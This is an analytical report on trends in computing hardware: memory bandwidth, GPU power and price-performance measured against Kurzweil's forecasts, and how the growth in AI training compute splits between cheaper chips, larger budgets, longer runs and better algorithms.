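The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth also exists at high precision. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. The gap also predates GPUs for AI. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over 20 years, peak computing speed grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold, and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold. The gap is still widening, but more slowly.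 From Nvidia's A100 of 2020 to the B200, arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold and bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

The gap would be wider without memory chips stacked next to the processor. These stacks are expensive, however. Ma and Patterson found that the cost of a given bandwidth from such memory rose by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary memory had fallen by more than half since 2022. The version introduced in 2026 gains bandwidth by doubling the number of connections to each stack, from 1,024 to 2,048, although each connection runs slightly slower. Memory designers are therefore also adding parallel parts instead of raising speeds.

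### Power

The C870 used up to 171 watts and the B300 uses 1,100. Power across all 102 GPUs grew more slowly, mainly because many were standard plug-in cards, which can draw at most about 300 watts without special power supplies and cabling. Companies that buy the fastest chips accept the heat and often use liquid cooling.

Higher power use explains only a small part of the growth. Peak speed per watt rose about 1,000-fold from the C870 to the B300, again partly because of lower precision, and higher power use accounts for the remaining factor of 6.4. By Dally's figures, speed has risen 5,000-fold since 2012 and efficiency 1,250-fold, so power use has risen fourfold.

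Under Dennard scaling, a chip of a given size became faster without using more power. GPU makers instead spread the work over more units at moderate clock speeds, reduced the energy of each operation, and then raised the power limit. They can keep raising it only as long as customers can supply the electricity and remove the heat.

### Work that cannot be split

A GPU usually runs a single sequence of instructions more slowly than a CPU does, because it has a slower clock and lacks the circuitry that CPUs use to speed up such a sequence. Computers with GPUs therefore still need CPUs to run the parts of a program that can't be split among the GPU's units, and by Amdahl's law those parts limit the total speedup.

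Even AI computation is partly serial. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time because each token depends on those before it. Ma and Patterson describe this stage as "inherently sequential" and limited by memory, whereas the model can process all the tokens of a user's question at once.

By a rough calculation, a B300 running a model with 70 billion weights for one user leaves its arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time. At one byte each, the weights take up 70 gigabytes, and an ordinary model has to read all of them for every new token. Reading them takes 9 milliseconds at the chip's bandwidth of about 7.7 trillion bytes per second, while the arithmetic, two operations per weight, would take 0.03 milliseconds at its peak 8-bit speed. The model therefore cannot write more than about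 110 tokens a second.

Companies recover much of the lost capacity by answering many users together, so the chip reads each weight once for all of them. This greatly increases the total number of tokens per second, but no single answer arrives sooner. Models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer take even longer, and faster arithmetic does little to shorten the delay.

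## How does measured price-performance since 2005 compare with Kurzweil's charts?

Computing has kept getting exponentially cheaper since 2005, but more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. He expected the computing power that a dollar buys to double every year or faster. In most measurements, it has doubled every one and a half to three years. At those rates, computing after two decades is between a hundred and several thousand times more expensive than he predicted.

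### What the chart measures

Kurzweil's chart shows how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, in constant dollars, for machines since about 1900. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line and a rising growth rate makes a line that curves upward. STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), the transcript of a Stanford talk, describes the points on one version as the "price performance leaders of their day", with other products below them, so the chart tracks the best price-performance available rather than that of a typical computer.

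Such different machines are hard to put on one scale, since the tabulator for the 1890 census could only count cards, while a modern processor runs any program. The source list for the 2005 book's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes computer histories, hobbyists' timelines and data from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec rated each machine by how much information it delivers per second, using 32-bit numbers and a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. His method requires only a few facts about each machine, but it ignores most of what later computers do.

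The Yale economist William Nordhaus built a more careful scale in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices with calculation by hand. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated the oldest machines by how fast they add, computers from about 1945 to 1975 by a formula calibrated on real tasks, and later ones by standard test programs.

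Errors could build up along such a chain, so a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on Nordhaus's index. The early data are much weaker, with estimates for the same machine differing by up to a factor of three. Speed also depends on the operator. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in four of five events.

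### Kurzweil's rate and his targets

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was now doubling every year. He fitted a formula to the data, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The year appears in an exponent inside another exponent, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2025. Between 2005 and 2025, S grows about a millionfold. Kurzweil usually gave audiences a simpler version. Fortune quoted him as saying, "Doubling every year is multiplying by 1,000 in ten years."

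To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's capacity. In 2001 he used 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 2005 book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, lowers this to 10^16 for imitating what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19. Both texts assume a population of ten billion and give nearly the same dates.

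| What the money buys | 2001 essay | 2005 appendix |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 | – |

The essay also contains a looser set of dates, with personal computers reaching one brain around 2020.

For the years from 2000 on, Kurzweil based these targets on the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this brought the dates forward by about six years. A fair test should therefore include the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do best.

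Kurzweil dated the singularity itself with a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his 2005 book. He expected the world to spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, the capacity of all human brains. Each year's new computers would then have a billion times that capacity, which he considered enough for a singularity in 2045.

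These figures don't fit the appendix well, because its formula reaches 10^26 only in 2049. The book's main text also has $1,000 buying 10^17 in the early 2030s, so getting to 10^26 by 2045 would take 30 doublings in about 14 years, or one every five or six months.

The 2005 book also projected clock speeds up to 2016, using the chip industry's 2002 plan. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, notes that actual speeds fell far short of the projection. But Kurzweil did not base his dates on clock speed.

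### The record before the stall

Nordhaus's data support the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported around 2000. The cost of a calculation halved every 1.1 years after 1980 (Nordhaus's figure of 64 per cent growth a year is in natural logarithms), compared with every 1.9 years between 1945 and 1980. His costs include interest, wear and running costs as well as the purchase price.

Kurzweil and Nordhaus differ about the earlier decades. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would multiply price-performance by about 10,000. Nordhaus found a gain of perhaps tenfold from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, followed by a sharp break around 1945, when electronic computers arrived. He found that progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, for reasons he could not determine, and sped up again in the 1980s.

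Kurzweil's formula for the law of accelerating returns has the growth rate rising smoothly, but in Nordhaus's data it jumped once, sagged and then recovered. A smooth curve can still pass close to all the points, because changes in the growth rate look small on a chart covering a century and many powers of ten. But this uneven history gives less reason than a smooth rise would to expect the rate to keep rising after 2005.

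Moravec noticed another possible source of the upward bend. On his chart, the points lie closer together in the 1990s, probably because competition drove poor performers off the market. If the worst machines disappear, a line through the middle of the points curves upward even when the best machines improve at a steady rate.

Nordhaus saw no slackening when he published in 2007, but his series ends in 2006, too soon after the stall to show its effects.

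### Processors after 2005

The stall did affect the price of computing on ordinary processors. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton set out to extend Nordhaus's work to 2022. They matched SPEC scores with the inflation-adjusted prices of individual chips, and analysed GPUs using Epoch AI's data on 32-bit speed and price. The table converts the annual changes they report, which are in base-10 logarithms, into doubling times for the computing that a dollar buys.

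| Period | Processors, average of four tests | Processors, whole-chip output on integer programs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | – |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 5.9 years | 3.7 years |

The whole-chip test counts every core, so it is the fairer one for Kurzweil's purpose. On that test, price-performance took more than twice as long to double after 2005 as it had before, so multicore processors did not maintain the earlier rate of improvement.

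Coyle and Hampton's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier". That is true of whole-chip speed, which kept growing at about the old rate until 2015, but not of speed per dollar. In their own results, the cost of processor computing fell significantly more slowly after 2005 on three of the four tests.

The 21-year figure for recent processors is less reliable. One of the four tests measures how fast a machine finishes a single floating-point task. It shows computing getting more expensive after 2015, which pulls down the average. SPEC scores also come mostly from servers, so they may not represent the computers most people buy.

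GPUs improved faster than processors in both periods, but their improvement slowed too. Buyers were also shifting from processors to GPUs, so the overall trend depends on how much weight each gets. Coyle and Hampton lacked sales figures, so they tried several assumptions about the GPU share. If GPUs rose from 1 per cent of computing in 2006 to about half by 2022, combined price-performance doubled every 3.6 years after 2015. If they reached only 5 per cent, it doubled every 16 years.

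### Graphics processors and AI chips

The most widely used estimate for GPUs comes from Epoch AI, which analysed 470 models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. The number of 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

For the 26 GPU models that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this faster growth came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, and the difference from the full set was not statistically significant. For the GPU with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible. An earlier series from AI Impacts, which followed GPUs with close to the best price-performance on the market until early 2017,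 gives 3.7 years.

Growth has been faster recently. In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by total spending on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters covering one change of generation are weak evidence of a long-run trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, in constant dollars, and does about 200 times as much work. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in about nine years, again a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

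Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts the 32-bit speed of AI chips per dollar of purchase price, in 2024 dollars. It includes only chips designed for machine learning or used to train large models. Its hardware data come from Epoch AI, as do Coyle and Hampton's GPU figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured doubling time depends most on numerical precision. Epoch AI lists three 2019 estimates by a researcher named Bergal, in which GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, every 3.0 years for 16-bit operations and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI considered the last figure unreliable because it rests on only nine data points, but one would expect faster improvement at lower precision. At its 2025 price of about $26,000,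 Nvidia's H100 provides 2.6 billion ordinary 32-bit operations per second per dollar and 38 billion 16-bit ones on its matrix units.

The spending-weighted series instead multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't count as an improvement. A switch to shorter numbers therefore can't explain the 1.7-year doubling time.

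The comparison also depends on whether one follows the best chip or the average purchase. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, while Google's TPU v6e offered 3.6 trillion per dollar. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI uses Google's cost of procuring its own chips but the market price for Nvidia's, which includes a large profit.

High profits make technical progress look slower than it is, but they don't account for the whole shortfall from Kurzweil's forecast. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that defends Kurzweil's curve, found that Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion and production costs of $17 billion in the year to January 2024. Selling everything at cost would have multiplied performance per dollar by 3.6, which is less than two doublings.

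Adjusting for inflation makes the least difference. Without the adjustment, growth in the spending-weighted series drops from 49 to 45 per cent a year. American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 2005 and 2025, so leaving inflation out of a 20-year comparison understates the improvement by less than one doubling.

### Twenty years at each rate

The table applies each doubling time to a period of 20 years, using the formula 2^(20/d).

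| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's yearly doubling | 1 year | 1,050,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, average AI chip sold, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 3,500-fold |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 810-fold |
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 280-fold |
| Epoch AI, best bargain each month | 2.95 years | 110-fold |
| AI Impacts, GPUs to early 2017 | 3.7 years | 42-fold |

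At a doubling time of 2.46 years, a millionfold gain takes 49 years instead of 20. Kurzweil's 2009 forecast to the Computer History Museum, of another billionfold gain in 25 years, is even less accurate. It implies a gain of about 1.3 million times by 2026, while a doubling time of 2.07 years gives about 300 times.

A defender of Kurzweil can object that GPU price-performance data leave out the gain from switching to GPUs. The forum post makes a version of this argument, that short, recent records capture only one paradigm and so miss the jumps between paradigms.

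The objection has some force. Intel's 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 cost $637 in 2004 and could do at most about 15 billion 32-bit operations per second, or 24 billion per $1,000. Two years later, Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX cost $599 and could do 346 billion, or 577 billion per $1,000. For work that suited a GPU, switching improved price-performance by a factor of 24, and a series that starts with GPUs in 2006 leaves out that gain.

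Price-performance still hasn't doubled every year, even counting the switch to GPUs. The post's main example is AMD's RX 7600 of 2023, which cost $270 and does 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is 79 trillion per $1,000, about 3,300 times the Pentium 4's figure, which means price-performance doubled about every 19 months between the two chips.

According to the post, the RX 7600 falls on Kurzweil's curve. Its author had found no published formula for the curve and fitted one by eye. Kurzweil's own formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023, which is 135 times what the RX 7600 delivers. Allowing for inflation since 2000 reduces the gap to about 80 times. A shortfall of that size is easy to overlook on a chart that covers so many powers of ten.

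Another commenter, who described himself as an AI researcher and former chip designer, tested whether progress was accelerating. He took the cheapest computing available at different dates and measured how long each hundredfold improvement took.

| Period | Time for a hundredfold gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 6 years | 11 months |
| 2003–2012 | 9 years | 16 months |
| 2012–2023 | 11 years | 20 months |

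This is a rough calculation from a list on Wikipedia, but it follows the price-performance leaders, as Kurzweil's chart does, and it includes the move to GPUs. Price-performance has improved about 10,000-fold since 2003, while Kurzweil's formula gives 740,000-fold. The doubling time also lengthened in each period, which contradicts the law's distinctive claim that the rate of growth keeps rising.

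### What Kurzweil's 2024 book plots

Kurzweil has extended his chart, and it shows faster growth than most other series. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it did when his 2005 book came out. That is a doubling every 16 months over 18 years.

The chart's last point is a 2023 Google AI chip, at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. Google's TPU v5e reaches that figure if its price is about $3,000 and the calculations counted are 8-bit integer operations, of which it does 393 trillion per second. Google doesn't sell the chip, so any price is an estimate, and the one in the forum post is $4,730. The machines at the 2005 end of the chart were ordinary processors doing more precise arithmetic, so some of the 11,200-fold gain comes from counting easier calculations.

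In a later talk, Kurzweil ended the chart with a new Nvidia chip and put the gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold. *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page of updates on his work, has a transcript. He has given the chip's performance as half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, nearly four times the figure for Google's chip. A further drop in precision probably explains much of the jump, since Nvidia had begun to advertise 4-bit speeds.

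A 75-quadrillion-fold gain in about 85 years is 56 doublings, or one every 18 months on average. By Kurzweil's own figures, growth since 2005 has been slightly faster than the average since 1939, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001 and much slower than his formula requires.

Kurzweil's figures also fall short of his first target. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, in 2023. At 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, it bought 1.3 × 10^14 that year, about one seventy-seventh of the target.

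### Can $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computing?

The comparison with Kurzweil's charts depends on which calculations one counts. For example, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Its 21,760 units for 32-bit numbers run at 2.41 GHz and together can do about 105 trillion operations per second. At 4 bits, the lowest precision it supports, its matrix units can do 1,676 trillion operations per second, or twice that with Nvidia's sparsity feature. The table divides each speed by the price.

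| Calculations counted | Per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 52 trillion | 190-fold |
| 4-bit | 840 trillion | 12-fold |
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 1,680 trillion | 6-fold |

The card misses Kurzweil's target on every measure, two years after the date he set. The 4-bit row without sparsity matches his method most closely, because he had neural-network calculations in mind. He expected those to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations, but on this card they are 16 times cheaper.

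Two smaller corrections nearly cancel each other out. Adjusting for inflation favours Kurzweil, because his $1,000 was worth about $1,650 in 2025 money. But he counted one calculation per connection, while Nvidia counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the card's score must be halved to match his method.

If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years from the card's release, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second in late 2033 at 4 bits and around 2043 at 32 bits. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the 4-bit date would be 2031. Kurzweil's target for one brain would be met about a decade late at 4 bits, the most favorable measure, and two decades late at 32 bits, the strictest.

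Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is even less certain than the hardware figures. He has said that estimates range from 10^14 to 10^16 and that he uses the higher. At 10^14, the RTX 5090 provides eight brains per $1,000 at 4 bits and about half a brain at 32 bits. At the 10^19 he gave for a detailed simulation, it falls short by a factor of 12,000 even at 4 bits. The choice of brain estimate therefore affects the result far more than the choice of precision.

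Charts of calculations per second per dollar also leave out the cost of memory. Kurzweil estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion connections. Storing one 4-bit number for each would take 50 terabytes, or the memory of about 1,600 RTX 5090 cards at 32 gigabytes each.

### Prices in the shortage of 2026

The current shortage has also made memory more expensive. From late 2025, manufacturers shifted production towards memory for AI servers, and prices of ordinary memory chips climbed. In January 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise by more than half in the first quarter.

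According to AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*, the price of memory fell tenfold every five years on average between 1957 and 2020, though much more slowly after 2010. A 55 per cent price rise undoes about a year of price declines at the long-run rate, and several years at the slower recent rate.

It is less clear that arithmetic on AI chips has become more expensive. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series stops at the end of 2025. It also holds the price of every chip except the H100 and H200 constant, so it would miss some of a later rise if a shortage made existing chips more expensive.

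Shops have often charged well above the RTX 5090's list price of $1,999. A buyer who pays $3,000 gets a third fewer calculations per dollar, which undoes about 17 months of progress if price-performance doubles every 2.46 years.

Shortages have probably affected the record before. Coyle and Hampton thought the disruption after 2020 might have worsened the slowdown in their data, but the slowdown had begun before the pandemic. Even if every price in 2026 were twice its normal level, that would explain only one of the roughly twelve doublings by which the average GPU has fallen behind Kurzweil's forecast over 20 years.

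## Did AI training grow through cheaper chips or through larger budgets?

AI training grew mainly through larger budgets. A dollar bought more computing each year, though less than Kurzweil had forecast. Companies more than made up the shortfall by using more chips and running them for longer.

### Fivefold growth a year

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the leading language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026). Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months and has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Kurzweil's yearly doubling would have produced about 50-fold growth over the same period.

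The latest part of the trend is less certain. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 after training it with about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the trend's rate, the leading model a year later would have used five times as many. Companies publish few such figures, so larger runs may have gone unreported. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives another possible reason why no larger run is known. Companies were short of computing power and had to divide it between initial training, later training and answering users, which left less for initial training. Grok 4 had also not proved markedly better than smaller models.

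### How much came from cheaper computing?

The AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 gained 49 per cent a year in performance per dollar. If training benefited at the same rate, the rest of the growth was a factor of

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

a year, from higher spending, longer runs and better use of the chips. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms give each one's share:

ln 1.49 / ln 5 ≈ 0.25

Cheaper computing therefore accounted for about a quarter of the growth. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval and for the rate Kurzweil forecast.

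| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Factor left to explain | Share from cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 (low end) | 3.7 | 19% |
| 1.49 (central estimate) | 3.4 | 25% |
| 1.66 (high end) | 3.0 | 31% |
| 2 (Kurzweil's yearly doubling) | 2.5 | 43% |

Even if chips had followed Kurzweil's forecast, cheaper computing would have supplied less than half of the growth.

Training costs give a rough check on the figure of 1.49. Epoch AI estimates that they have risen 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.43 a year for the increase in computing per dollar, close to that figure. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found slower growth over a longer period, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting hardware, energy and staff.

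The calculation has two weaknesses. It combines a compute trend that starts in 2020 with a price trend that starts in 2023, and the price trend uses peak speeds, which chips seldom reach in practice.

Epoch AI's data on all AI chips sold avoid the mismatch in dates. Quarterly spending on these chips rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. Together, these increases multiplied the computing power sold per quarter by 40, and cheaper computing again accounts for one-fourth of the growth. However, most of these chips did not train leading models, and the performance figures still use peak speeds.

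Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into physical parts. Each year, chips were 1.41 times as fast as the year before, companies used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips accounted for 27 per cent of the growth, more chips for 41 per cent and longer runs for 33 per cent. The share from faster chips is close to the share from price-performance, but this is partly a coincidence because chip speed leaves out price. Better use of the chips added little, as the share of peak speed that developers achieved rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with suitable data.

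### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Longer runs are the first of these sources likely to give out. A company that starts training later can use better chips and better methods, but has less time before its deadline. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and that a run keeps whatever it started with. What a run of length L achieves by a fixed date is then proportional to

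L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the best length 8.6 months.

Training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020. At that pace they will reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaces the gain from longer runs, growth in training compute will drop from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Companies could replace it by using more chips, which would make growth depend more on larger budgets.

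### The spending behind the growth

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their capital expenditure (spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) is therefore a fair guide to how much money goes into AI.

Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts capital spending by Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $359 billion in 2025, up from $31 billion a decade earlier. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a higher 2025 figure, $416 billion, for a group of companies it does not name. Counts can differ because some include leased equipment.

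*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in October that the same four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes xAI, for a total of as much as $828 billion.

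Only part of this money is spent on training leading models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A large share is also spent on buildings. Data centres accounted for about 35 per cent of Google's technical investment in the third quarter of 2026, and servers and networking equipment made up the rest.

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while training compute is growing about 5-fold. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4 of this twofold gap. The largest runs must therefore also have taken a growing share of the world's AI chips, rising by roughly another factor of 1.4 a year. This share cannot keep growing indefinitely.

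### Electricity, memory and construction time

Companies need time to turn money into computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long they must wait at each level of investment.

| What the company needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
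| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. Investors who are unsure of the returns will check the results of each expansion before paying for the next, so longer waits slow the growth. On the trend at the time of the essay, a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips would have arrived around 2030. The essay's adjustment for these waits moves that date to about 2035.

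Electricity is one reason for the longer waits. The largest AI data centres now need about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI estimates that one 1.1-gigawatt site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost $35 billion. At that price, $730 billion would pay for data centres needing about 23 gigawatts, the output of about 23 large nuclear reactors. This overstates the electricity the companies need, because they also spend on other things.

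xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in only 122 days, and since it opened in August 2024 the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. But shortages had appeared by late 2026. Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood: "We still have demand that exceeds supply".

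The memory shortage, by contrast, raises spending without adding computing power. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta attributed an earlier increase in its 2026 plan to "expectations for higher component pricing" as chips and memory became more expensive. Some of the growth in capital expenditure therefore reflects higher component prices. New memory factories take years to build, so a larger budget cannot quickly end the shortage.

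### Better algorithms

AI developers also learned to get more from each operation. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold each year, with a wide range of twofold to sixfold. At the threefold rate, a developer can reach the same result a year later with a third of the operations. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, this gives a 15-fold yearly gain in what engineers call effective compute. Cheaper computing supplied about 15 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, or between 12 and 17 per cent across the range for methods.

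Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the effect on users' bills. The group, at MIT, collected the lowest prices that companies charged for running language models between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied them by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Counting tokens matters because a newer model may charge less for each one and use many more of them. The group then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

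ln(price) = β0 + β1 × ln(Y / (1 − Y)) + β2 × t

Y is the share of problems the model solves and t is time in years. The coefficient β2 measures how the price changes at a fixed score, and the price falls by a factor of e^(−β2) each year. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
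| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software estimate is based on so few models that the true price may not have fallen at all. For the other two benchmarks, the price of a given score fell much faster than Kurzweil forecast for computing, where he expected prices to halve each year.

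Most of that fall came from sources other than cheaper hardware. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Competition should keep their prices close to cost, so falling profit margins explain less of the decline. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves roughly threefold progress a year from algorithms. But this result depends on tracking only the best models. When all open-weight models are included, the science benchmark shows no algorithmic progress after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

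Meanwhile, the cost of completing a benchmark with the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because such models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning. Holding the price constant cuts the measured rate of progress by about half on the science questions, but by only about 15 per cent on the mathematics problems. A user with a fixed budget therefore saw slower progress than the record scores suggest, at least in science.

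### Is investment part of the mechanism?

A defender of accelerating returns can answer that budgets are part of the theory, since Kurzweil's 2001 equations include spending. On this view, good results attract money, which buys more computing, which produces better results. Kurzweil also expected the world to spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders alone will probably reach that sum in 2027. Customers are paying more too. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's grew by 48 per cent.

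Kurzweil assumed that spending would grow exponentially, but his equations don't require it. A sceptic can point out that growth bought with rising budgets must slow when budgets grow more slowly. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at the five largest owners of AI chips was growing about 70 per cent a year, while cash from their operations was growing about 23 per cent. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

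If capital expenditure kept growing 70 per cent a year from $730 billion, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of the American economy. Moore made the same kind of projection when he plotted the chip industry's revenue against world output. But the forecasts on Vanguard's chart rise to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay almost flat until 2030. With flat spending, the computing power that companies add each year would grow only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of about 1.5 a year instead of 2.5.

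The sceptic is right that budgets cannot keep rising at this rate, though when they slow depends on whether revenue catches up. If budgets stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at their estimated rates, effective compute would still rise about 4.5-fold a year. That figure is probably too high, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips.

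AI systems that do AI research could reduce this dependence on budgets, and they would be the closest match to Kurzweil's idea that each generation of tools builds the next. According to price data from Gundlach and colleagues, research help at a fixed level of ability becomes several times cheaper each year, so a laboratory could afford much more of it. But original research would probably need the strongest models, which the same data show are becoming more expensive to run, and an automated researcher would use chips that its experiments also need. Epoch AI's essay on lead times says AI and robots might also speed up construction, but calls this very speculative.
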